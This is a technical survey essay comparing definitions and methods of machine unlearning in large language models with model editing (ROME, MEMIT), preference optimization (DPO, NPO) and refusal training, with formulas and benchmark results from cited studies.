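# How LLM unlearning relates to model editing, alignment fine-tuning and refusal training

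## The question and the competing definitions of unlearning

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for making a trained model lose something it learned in training. A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, and no part of those weights corresponds to a single document as a database row can. Deleting a document from the training files does not change the trained model. Training a new model without the document removes its effect, but retraining a large model for every removal request is too expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead.

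Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. Much of the early work responded to the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the deletion of their data. Researchers asked what should happen to a model that had already learned from that data. They later applied the term to removing copyrighted novels, toxic language and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the goal widened with generative AI, from removing the effect of particular training data to also keeping certain content out of a model's outputs.

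The wider goal made unlearning similar to three other interventions. Model editing changes a model's answer about a specific fact while leaving the rest the same. Researchers often write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *The Tokens Remember* (2026) defines editing as replacing the object to give (s, r, o*), and unlearning as suppressing the association until the model behaves as if it had never trained on it. Alignment fine-tuning shifts a model towards responses people prefer, after the main training run. Its best-known forms are RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests or to say that it does not know.

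Unlearning, model editing, alignment fine-tuning and refusal training can all work by further training on chosen prompts and responses, and some of their methods use the same loss function. Researchers therefore disagree about how to distinguish unlearning from the other three. This matters in practice because a company that says it has "unlearned" a dataset may mean that the data no longer affect the model, or only that the model no longer reproduces them.

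### One objective, several interventions

The overlap shows in a formula that Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give as a common way to write the problem down:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt and ℓ is the prediction loss, which is low when the model gives a response a high probability. D_f is the forget set, the examples whose influence or content should be removed, and D_r is the retain set, the examples on which the model should behave as before. The target response y_f is what the method trains the model to say on the forget set. The number λ ≥ 0 sets the weight given to the retain set. Liu and colleagues add that this may be neither the only nor the best formulation.

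The formula does not specify y_f, and the choice of y_f determines the kind of intervention. Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books by replacing the books' vocabulary with generic words, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Minimising the forget term with that target teaches the model a new answer, as editing does. If y_f is "I don't know", the same computation is refusal training. Gradient ascent has no target. It raises the loss on the original answer y, which makes the forget term −ℓ(y | x; θ), and leaves open what the model will produce instead.

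Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, divide methods into targeted and untargeted, depending on whether they specify a target response. They object that untargeted methods approximate behaviour that is unpredictable and may involve hallucination, meaning fluent but false answers. Specifying a target does not by itself solve this problem. Liu and colleagues similarly worry that replacements like "Skyball" blur the line between a legitimate response and a hallucinated one.

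In their section on methods, Liu and colleagues compare unlearning with model editing and with reinforcement learning. They say that unlearning, unlike editing, creates no new answers, which fits poorly with using "Skyball" as a target. They also present unlearning as an alternative way to align a model, attractive because examples of bad responses cost less to collect than examples of good ones. Their closing list of research directions covers robustness, benchmarks, interpretability and regulation, but does not explicitly include the question of how to distinguish unlearning from related methods.

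Their definition raises that question because it aims both to eliminate the influence of the unlearning target and to remove the model capabilities associated with it. They say that data influence matters more for intellectual property and capabilities more for safety. They also allow a forget set that lies partly or wholly outside the training data, such as synthetic text about an unwanted concept. Yet they treat retraining without the forget set as the gold standard for evaluation. That standard doesn't work if none of the forget set was in the training data, because retraining without it reproduces the original model, which therefore passes the test without any unlearning.

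### Three ways of drawing the line

The narrowest definition comes from Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They reserve "machine unlearning" for dataset-defined deletion. Let D be the training set, F ⊆ D the forget set, and R = D∖F everything else. Training from scratch on R gives the retrained reference, Θ_R. Because starting weights and the order of examples vary from run to run, the definition compares distributions over models, written 𝓛. Exact deletion requires of the altered model Θ′ that

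$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

and approximate deletion that Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ, for some explicit measure of distance and some tolerance τ. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one example can affect a result. For every set E of possible outcomes it requires

$$\Pr[\Theta'\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in E]+\delta,$$

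and the same with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. When ε and δ are small, someone inspecting the model can hardly tell whether it lost the data or never had them.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) shows how much the choice of distance matters. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to small open models, with fewer than two billion parameters, and trained a matching reference that never saw the facts to be forgotten. Repeating the reference run changed the loss on individual held-out facts by up to 0.93 nats (a unit of log-loss) at the ninetieth percentile. Any one retrained model is therefore only one of many possible results, and a tolerance tighter than that variation is meaningless. They also found that models acceptably close to the reference on the phrasings used in training still held much of the material they were meant to forget. On new paraphrases, their loss was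 on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, so a claim to have matched retraining means little without the prompts used to check it.

Yoon and colleagues group the other methods that the literature calls unlearning by their aim. Some methods lower the probability of chosen outputs, and some scramble the model's internal activations so that it becomes unreliable on a topic. Others edit knowledge or train refusals. The last group intervenes at inference time, for example with a filter around an unchanged model. The groups overlap, and they concede that suppression and alignment can be hard to distinguish. In their view, none of these aims includes a guarantee that the model will resemble the retrained reference.

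Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reference models in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They call dataset-defined deletion "untraining" because it reverses training on particular examples, and its reference is a model trained on D∖F. They want to reserve "unlearning" for removing a concept or behaviour, where the forget set F is only a sample of F_full, the set of all training examples of that concept or behaviour. The reference is then a model trained on D∖F_full. The method receives only F and has to generalise to the rest of F_full, much as ordinary learning generalises beyond the training examples.

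They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three still classifies the circles correctly, because many other circles remain, but gets the star wrong, because few stars do. Concept removal would have it fail on every circle and every star. Behind the picture is a measure called the memorization score. For a training example i, with input x_i and correct answer y_i, it is

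$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where A is the training algorithm and f a model that it produces. The score is close to zero when other examples already teach the same thing. For a forget set of such examples, Triantafillou and colleagues conclude, untraining can leave the model as it is, whereas concept removal would demand a large change. The two goals coincide when the forget set already holds every example of the concept.

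Ren and colleagues, in *SoK* (2025; short for "systematization of knowledge"), first define unlearning in general terms as closeness to a retrained model. They then sort methods by intention, according to whether a method aims to remove knowledge from inside the model or only to suppress its effects on behaviour. They classify fine-tuning on refusals as suppression and gradient ascent as removal. Intention is a reasonable guide to how to test a method but a weak guide to what the method achieved. Ren and colleagues themselves report that many methods intended to remove knowledge in practice suppress its effects. They leave open whether true removal is achievable or needed.

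Bogen and colleagues also use the terms "removal" and "suppression", but they classify methods by the guarantee each provides. Removal means training without the data, or using a procedure proven to give a similar result. Further training that only makes unwanted output less likely is suppression, and they say such methods "bear more resemblance to alignment techniques". Under this definition, gradient ascent moves from removal to suppression.

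The two 2026 proposals use the word "unlearning" for different problems. When a person asks a company to delete their records from a model, Yoon and colleagues call the task machine unlearning, while Triantafillou and colleagues call it untraining. When a laboratory uses a sample of virology papers to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, Triantafillou and colleagues call that unlearning, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as behaviour control under a policy. The proposals differ more in terminology than in substance. Once someone has decided which documents make up the concept, concept removal has the same reference as deletion with a larger forget set. The remaining difference is that the method for concept removal must generalise from a sample of those documents to the whole set.

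### A fact in ten documents

Suppose that ten training documents state that a chemist named Mara Lind was born in Turku. The forget set holds two of them. Before any intervention the model answers "Turku" when a user asks where Lind was born. What it should answer afterwards depends on the goal:

| Goal | Standard of comparison | Answer to "Where was Lind born?" |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset-defined deletion | A model trained without the two documents | Probably "Turku", as readily as that model gives it |
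| Concept removal | A model trained on none of the ten | Whatever an uninformed model produces, such as a guess or "I don't know" |
| Model editing | The new fact that the editor supplies, say Oslo | "Oslo", in every phrasing |
| Non-disclosure policy | The operator's rule | No birthplace, however the user asks |

"Turku" is therefore very likely the right answer for deletion and the wrong one for everything else in the table. A model that declines to answer satisfies the policy but has probably failed at deletion, because the eight remaining documents are still legitimate sources. Deletion would visibly change the model's output only for content found in just the two deleted documents, such as their exact wording or a detail about Lind's school. For the same reason, each of the ten documents has a memorization score near zero for the birthplace, although removing all ten at once would remove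 the fact.

Concept removal also requires defining the concept, because the documents do not define it. It could be Lind's birthplace, Lind, or chemists from Turku, and each choice gives a different F_full and a different reference model.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DUSK*, measured a case of this kind. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. Sixty professors appeared in all five documents, and each document had twelve more who appeared nowhere else. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on all five documents, then tried various methods of making it forget one. Because the professors existed only in the fine-tuning data, retraining a reference model without that document took little compute. Retraining removed almost exactly what only that document had taught. On a score for overlap with the correct answers, the reference model got 5.2 on the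 twelve professors unique to the deleted document, while the model trained on all five documents got 83.8. On the shared professors, the two models got 98.3 and 98.6.

None of the nine method configurations came near this. Gradient ascent lowered the score on shared facts to 50.7 and still left 24.3 on the unique facts, which should have been forgotten. A method that scrambles internal activations preserved shared facts best, at 74.0, but left 55.1 on the unique ones. Some of the damage comes from the set-up, since Jeung and colleagues stopped each run only once the score on facts found solely in the remaining documents had dropped below 70. But relative to the reference, every method damaged shared facts at least as much as those facts, and usually more. The methods evidently targeted everything in the deleted document, which is closer to concept removal than to deletion, and they removed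 it only partly.

### Objections to a strict definition

Retraining is infeasible for the models that matter most. Liu and colleagues point out that even with enough computing power, the relevant data is hard to find in a pretraining corpus, and every new request would require another run. Yoon and colleagues reply that the difficulty of reaching a goal does not change the goal. In their conference slides, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), they write that "hard to measure is no license to blur the term." When a full retrained reference is out of the question, they accept a proxy if the researchers state what it approximates. The proxy can be a checkpoint from before the data was added, a smaller model retrained in full, or a repeat of the fine-tuning stage alone. This argument is convincing, though it means that a developer without good records of the training data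 can make hardly any claim of deletion. That seems right, since such a developer does not know what it would be deleting.

Another objection is that the contents of the weights don't matter if nobody can get the private address or the weapon recipe out of the system. Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often sufficient when the application only needs control of outputs. They say it is not enough when someone requires the influence of the data to be gone, or when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model. Blocking the examples in the forget set can also leave derived capabilities in place, which are general skills that reach beyond those examples.

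A model can also reveal information that has been deleted from its training data. Bogen and colleagues note that a model may produce a telephone number it never saw because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. A model retrained without one person's records may infer that person's health from data about similar people, once a user supplies a few details in the prompt. Deletion therefore doesn't guarantee non-disclosure, and an operator who needs both has to implement and test each.

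A related complaint is that the retrained reference may be a poor model to imitate, because it may hallucinate about things it no longer has evidence for and may still answer from duplicates, as in the case of Lind. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that deletion was never meant to guarantee factual accuracy or silence. Someone who wants the model to abstain in those cases should present that as a preference about behaviour.

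A simpler option might be to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers. Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided the qualifier also limits what counts as evidence. A paper on "data unlearning" would have to report similarity to a retrained reference, and a falling score on forget-set questions would not be enough. Triantafillou and colleagues are less willing. They argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" leave unclear whether the adjective describes the method's input or its result. For example, either term could apply if someone feeds in three data points and an entire concept disappears. They also want more than for each paper to state its own problem setting, since a shared vocabulary would let researchers transfer results and choose suitable metrics. To show the harm of lacking one, they cite work on corrupted training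 data, in which algorithms built for a fully known forget set failed badly when the researchers had found only part of the corruption. Qualifiers could prevent such confusion if they named the reference model, as in "unlearning relative to D∖F", which is awkward but unambiguous.

Triantafillou and colleagues raise the hardest objection to their own definition. Concept removal assumes a set F_full that someone could in principle remove from the training data, but some capabilities have no such set. Edge detection in vision models, for example, may arise from many different images, none of which is specifically an example of edge detection. Bogen and colleagues find the same problem with less abstract targets. It is unclear whether removing Spider-Man from an image model should mean deleting only the copyrighted pictures, or also photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything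 related to comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also make the model much less useful.

Requests to remove dangerous knowledge often leave its scope undefined. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting how to make a bomb covers only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well, and observe that a policy, not the data, determines the answer. If the policy can at least identify a set of documents, concept removal is still well defined and researchers could test it on a small model. If it can't, there is no counterfactual model to compare with, and a developer can support a claim that a capability is gone only by trying to bring it back.

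## Unlearning and model editing

A common approach to model editing is to find where the model stores a fact and change only the weights there. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known editor of this kind, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In one of their examples, they change the model's stored location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris.

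### How an edit works

To locate facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues ran it on 1,000 factual statements. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal activation at a time to its normal value and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the last token of the subject's name (a token is a word or a piece of one) recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

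ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a memory. The matrix receives a key, a vector that represents the subject, and returns a value, a vector that represents what the model has stored about the subject. The edit has three steps:

1. Compute a key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the layer's activations at the end of the name over 50 short random contexts.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty keeps its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the subject remains a tower.
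3. Change the matrix so that it returns v\* for k\*:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and the formula changes the values stored under other keys as little as possible. The edit works in one direction only, so the reverse association, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", needs a separate edit.

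ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), computes a new hidden state for each fact, then calculates weight changes for all the facts together and spreads them over several layers. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, gave the desired answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of their paraphrases. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it gave the desired answer to 21.0% of the edited prompts, a lower share than before any editing.

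Researchers judge an edit by three tests. Efficacy means the model prefers the new answer on the edited prompt, and generalisation means it also does so on paraphrases. Locality, or specificity, means other facts stay the same, so that other Seattle landmarks remain in Seattle. On a set of false facts built by Meng and colleagues, ROME scored 100.0% for efficacy, 96.4% for generalisation and 75.4% for locality, compared with 78.1% for locality in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning matched ROME's efficacy but reached only 40.4% for locality. These efficacy scores only require the new answer to be more probable than the old one, so "Seattle" can remain quite likely after a successful edit.

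### Does unlearning create new answers?

Liu and colleagues list three similarities between editing and unlearning. They share an aim when editing is used to erase information, both must avoid changing the model outside a given scope, and both can locate the relevant part of the model before changing it. The paper also lists three differences. The right response after unlearning is sometimes unknown, whereas an editor specifies it. Unlearning "does not create new answer mappings". Unlearning should also alter the long-term memory in the weights, whereas some editing methods change only working memory, meaning the activations while the model runs.

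The difference in memory does not separate unlearning from ROME or MEMIT, because those methods also change weights. Gradient ascent differs from editing because it has no known target response, but some other unlearning methods do specify one. The claim about answer mappings would be a sharper distinction, but the Harry Potter method, which Liu and colleagues count as unlearning, appears to be a counterexample.

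Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, set out to approximate retraining without the books, so for every token they estimated what a model that had never read them would predict. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic replacements. The original model then read the altered text, and its predictions became the training targets for the original text. They combined this with another estimate, for which they trained a copy of the model further on the books and compared the two models' scores for each possible next token:

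$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}})$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the formula lowers the score of every token that the extra training made more likely and leaves the other scores unchanged.

After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 0.22 to almost zero, and the most likely continuation was "the". This is roughly what we would expect from a model that did not know the books. But the model also gave new, false answers, describing Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and giving him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends.

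The new answers are arguably incidental to unlearning. Someone who moves the Space Needle to Paris wants the model to answer "Paris", while Eldan and Russinovich were not trying to make their model mention the cat. A model never trained on Harry Potter might also guess. This defence is reasonable, but it separates unlearning from editing only by purpose, because the training did create new mappings. It also needs evidence that the unlearned model's guesses resemble those of a model retrained without the books. Eldan and Russinovich had no such model for comparison, since the original had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain.

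### Editing a fact to "I don't know"

Some researchers still treat unlearning and model editing as separate fields. *OFFSIDE* (2025), a benchmark for removing football rumours from models that handle images and text, describes them as having their own data formats and evaluation standards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, instead treat unlearning as a special case of editing that replaces a fact's object with an empty answer. They argue that a refusal can stand in for the empty answer, because a modern chat model that never learned a fact would express ignorance.

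Li and colleagues tested five editors against four unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. One task was to forget 40 questions from the TOFU unlearning benchmark about real-world facts the models had learned in pretraining. The other was to forget 20 questions from the PISTOL dataset about invented contracts, which the researchers had first taught the models by fine-tuning. The scores below are for Llama-2-7B and measure overlap with the correct answer, so they should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

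| Method | Pretrained facts: forget | Pretrained facts: retain | Fine-tuned facts: forget | Fine-tuned facts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ROME (editing) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO (unlearning) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

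AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT but restricts its changes to directions that should leave other knowledge intact, and WISE stores edits in a separate side memory. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set. The two newer editors, AlphaEdit and WISE, did better than the unlearning methods on pretrained facts. The unlearning methods had the better balance on fine-tuned facts, and ROME ruined the model in both cases. AlphaEdit held up best when the questions were rephrased, with its forget score on pretrained facts rising only from 0.08 to 0.14.

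ROME and MEMIT improved greatly when Li and colleagues merged several questions into one prompt with a single refusal as the target. Their combined score adds the retain score to one minus the forget score, so a perfect model scores 2, and a model that is useless or has forgotten nothing scores 1. With 80 questions merged in groups of five, ROME reached 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632, against 1.596 for gradient difference and 1.123 for DPO. Merging is possible because the same "I don't know" fits every question, whereas a normal edit needs a different object for each fact.

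A low overlap score does not show that the model learned to refuse. For example, when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago." Li and colleagues got better refusals by having the model write one tailored to each question before the edit. They also write that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining, but none of their four metrics compares the edited model with a retrained one.

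Hossain and Kagal (2025) made that comparison in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They took a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on questions about TOFU's invented authors and tried to remove a tenth of those questions. They tested ROME, WISE and IKE; IKE does not change the weights, but puts examples of the new fact in the prompt. The new answer was the word "dummy", an incorrect answer or an evasive one. They then compared the edited model with a reference model fine-tuned only on the other nine tenths of the questions, using a statistical test of how strongly each favoured correct answers over incorrect ones. A p-value above 0.05 meant that the test found no significant difference between the two models.

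Only two combinations passed. ROME with "dummy" had a p-value of 0.121, but it scored only 0.153 for general usefulness, compared with 0.614 for the reference model. IKE with incorrect answers had a p-value of 0.249 and a usefulness score of 0.473, but all the information remained in the model's weights. WISE stayed useful but forgot almost nothing, partly because the version tested did not apply its edits when generating text. None of the four standard unlearning methods passed.

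Even a pass is weak evidence of deletion, because the test covers only one statistic. On the forgotten questions, the reference model's answers had an overlap of 0.408 with the correct ones, since a plausible wrong answer repeats much of the question. ROME's overlap was only 0.041, and anyone reading the two models' answers could immediately tell them apart.

### Replacing a fact or removing it

A model that gives a new answer may still have the old one stored. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that many unlearning methods add confusing knowledge and remove none. They define unlearning by the model's uncertainty:

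$$H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;D)\approx H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;D\setminus F)$$

X is the subject, R the relation, Y the possible objects, D the training data and F the fact to remove. H is entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The altered model should be as uncertain about the answer as one trained without the fact. Obfuscation only moves probability from the true answer to a few distractors, so the entropy stays too low. A question that rules out the distractors may then recover the true answer. The definition is looser than dataset-defined deletion, since two models can be equally uncertain while favouring different answers.

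Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about real people. Their main example of obfuscation was WHP+, a successor to the Harry Potter method that trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in. On five-option questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.26% to 36.73%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. For one pair of people, accuracy rose from 48.72% to 71.79%. The model also answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question, true or false, so its correct answers there are poor evidence that it remembered anything.

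Sun and colleagues' own method trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. Accuracy fell to 18.86%, and the model refused 92.72% of open questions, compared with 9.23% for WHP+. They adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, so the high refusal rate is less impressive than it looks. Equal probabilities are also an artificial target, since a model that had never heard of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach might still guess from his name that he was born in Germany. Sun and colleagues see "no clear boundary" between obfuscation and unlearning because they expect training on unlimited distractors to amount to removal.

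Made-up replacements can also damage the rest of the model. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared methods on a benchmark of 200 public figures by dividing the accuracy lost on unrelated questions by the accuracy lost on the targets. For Llama-3-8B, this ratio was 1.30 for plain fine-tuning on false passages, 0.92 and 0.61 for two variants that use preference training, and 0.28 for gradient ascent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the variant at 0.61, which forgot much more than gradient ascent did, because deeper forgetting may reduce unrelated accuracy more for each point of target accuracy lost.

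Ye and colleagues attribute part of the problem to contradictions among the false passages. One may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as London, so training on them pushes the weights in different directions. Nearly half of all pairs of false passages had conflicting gradients, compared with fewer than a tenth of pairs of true passages. When every passage followed one consistent false biography, accuracy on the targets fell from 0.488 to 0.376, while accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed. Mixing in even a tenth of the contradictory passages removed the benefit. Using a consistent biography makes the method more like editing, because the model must now learn one new object for each relation.

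Even when the false passages are consistent, fine-tuning on them trains the model to make things up. On a general test of hallucination, the share of sound answers fell from 0.708 to 0.382 after plain fine-tuning on false passages, but only to 0.657 after gradient ascent. This supports the view that replacement adds something to the model, in this case a tendency to make things up on unrelated topics.

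A model can still give its old answer after editing or unlearning. *The Tokens Remember* reports tests of six techniques across five models and six datasets. The old answer still appeared for 38.6% of the alternative ways of splitting the same text into tokens, and no technique suppressed it for all of them. The study covers methods that locate and change a small part of the model, but not unlearning by broader fine-tuning.

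A surviving trace of the old fact matters in editing only if it affects the output. The three tests of an edit check whether the new answer appears where it should and nowhere else, and editing doesn't require knowing which documents the old answer came from. Deletion has no target answer and succeeds when the model resembles the retrained reference, even if that reference still gives the old answer, as it probably would for Mara Lind's birthplace.

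## Preference optimization and whether NPO is unlearning

Model editing supplies a new answer, while alignment fine-tuning often uses two answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO), now a standard baseline in unlearning research, takes a loss from alignment and leaves out the preferred answer. It uses this loss for unlearning, and researchers disagree about how to classify it.

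### From human feedback to NPO

In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives a response y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). The language model then writes responses of its own, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

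Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to a response, and π_0 is the model before this training. The KL divergence measures how much their outputs differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Papers on alignment call π_0 the "reference model", but in unlearning it is different from the retrained reference because it still has the knowledge to be forgotten.

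DPO does without the separate reward model. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, set out the steps. The RLHF objective has an exact solution π\*, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by e^{R/β} and rescaled. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. DPO assumes that people prefer response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}). Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the loss is

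$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat each example in the forget set as a rejected response without a preferred partner. They drop the y_w term and multiply by 2/β. Writing r for π_θ(y | x)/π_0(y | x), the response's current probability divided by its original one, gives

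$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

Without a preferred response, Z(x) no longer cancels, and NPO omits it. The resulting loss is the same as DPO's with an imaginary preferred response whose probability never changes. NPO therefore keeps the form of DPO's loss but is no longer justified as a model of people's choices, so the case for it has to rest on how it behaves in training.

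### Why NPO collapses more slowly than gradient ascent

Gradient ascent minimises log π_θ(y | x), which can fall without limit. NPO's loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

This is gradient ascent's gradient multiplied by the weight w. For a single example, NPO therefore pushes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent and changes only the step size. Training starts at r = 1, where w is also 1. When the response has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, w is about 0.02 for β = 1, so the example has almost no further effect. For β = 0.1, w is still 0.77. As β approaches zero, w approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

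The low β makes more sense given that r refers to a whole response. In a 50-token answer, r drops to 0.01 when the probability of each token falls by only about 9%. With β = 1, training on that answer would practically stop at that point. With β = 0.1, w does not fall to 0.02 until r is around 10⁻²⁰.

Gradient ascent has no such brake, so it keeps pushing on responses the model has already stopped giving. The model soon produces gibberish on other topics too, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. They analysed the difference in logistic regression, a much simpler model, assuming that the inputs were nearly unrelated and that there were no more forget examples than input dimensions. The weights kept moving away from their starting values under both methods, but the distance grew in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and only with the logarithm of that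 number under NPO.

When the forget set has many examples, w also changes which examples affect the update most. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, estimated how a step on each example would affect the forgotten and retained data in Llama-2-7B. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples that did little harm to the retained data, but those examples also contributed less to forgetting. It gave small weights to some other examples that the model could have forgotten with little harm to the retained data.

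Zhang and colleagues' original results made NPO popular. In 2024 they tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned on TOFU's 200 invented authors. They compared each unlearned model with a retrained reference, using the same p-value that Hossain and Kagal later applied to editors. For forgetting 5% of the authors, only NPO variants passed by scoring above 0.05. For 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set passed and kept the model useful. With a larger weight on the retain set, it also passed at 50% and 90%. However, these results show each method at the epoch where its p-value peaked, which a developer could not identify without a retrained model.

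Training on the retain set raised the forgetting score as well as the usefulness score, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts, so the model gave fluent wrong answers, much like the retrained model's, rather than gibberish that would have lowered its forgetting score.

NPO did less well in later tests. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained for fewer epochs with a different retention term, NPO's p-values on Llama-2-7B were below 0.0001 for both 5% and 10%. This suggests that a pass depends heavily on tuning, although it is not a direct replication. NPO is also no longer the best method on the benchmark. For 10%, Qin and colleagues report 0.86 for their own method and 0.45 for its strongest competitor.

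### Where the probability goes

Neither gradient ascent nor NPO has a target response, but the probability taken from the forgotten answer has to go somewhere. Suppose a model is asked about Mara Lind and can give three answers: "born in Turku" with probability 0.7, "a native of Turku" with 0.2, and "born in Oslo" with 0.1. It computes these from scores called logits. The gradient of log p₁ with respect to the three logits is

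$$(1-p_1,\;-p_2,\;-p_3)=(0.3,\;-0.2,\;-0.1).$$

A gradient-ascent step of size one against "born in Turku" therefore changes the logits by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, which makes the new probabilities about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The most likely alternative gains most, and each further step widens its lead over the other alternative. After five steps the probabilities are 0.017, 0.886 and 0.097. The most likely answer now names Turku in other words, and its probability is higher than the original answer's was at the start. NPO's first step is identical, since w = 1, but its later steps are smaller.

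In a real model, training against one of the two phrasings may lower the probability of both, because they share the word "Turku". But it is well established that updates of this kind generally move probability towards alternatives the model already favours. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, credit Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland with showing this analytically for a single update.

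According to Triantafillou and colleagues, Kemou Li and co-authors found in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) that models trained with gradient ascent or NPO stopped generating the target text but still produced paraphrases containing the unwanted knowledge. To fix this, Li and co-authors suppress the model's own "beliefs" as well as the responses in the forget set.

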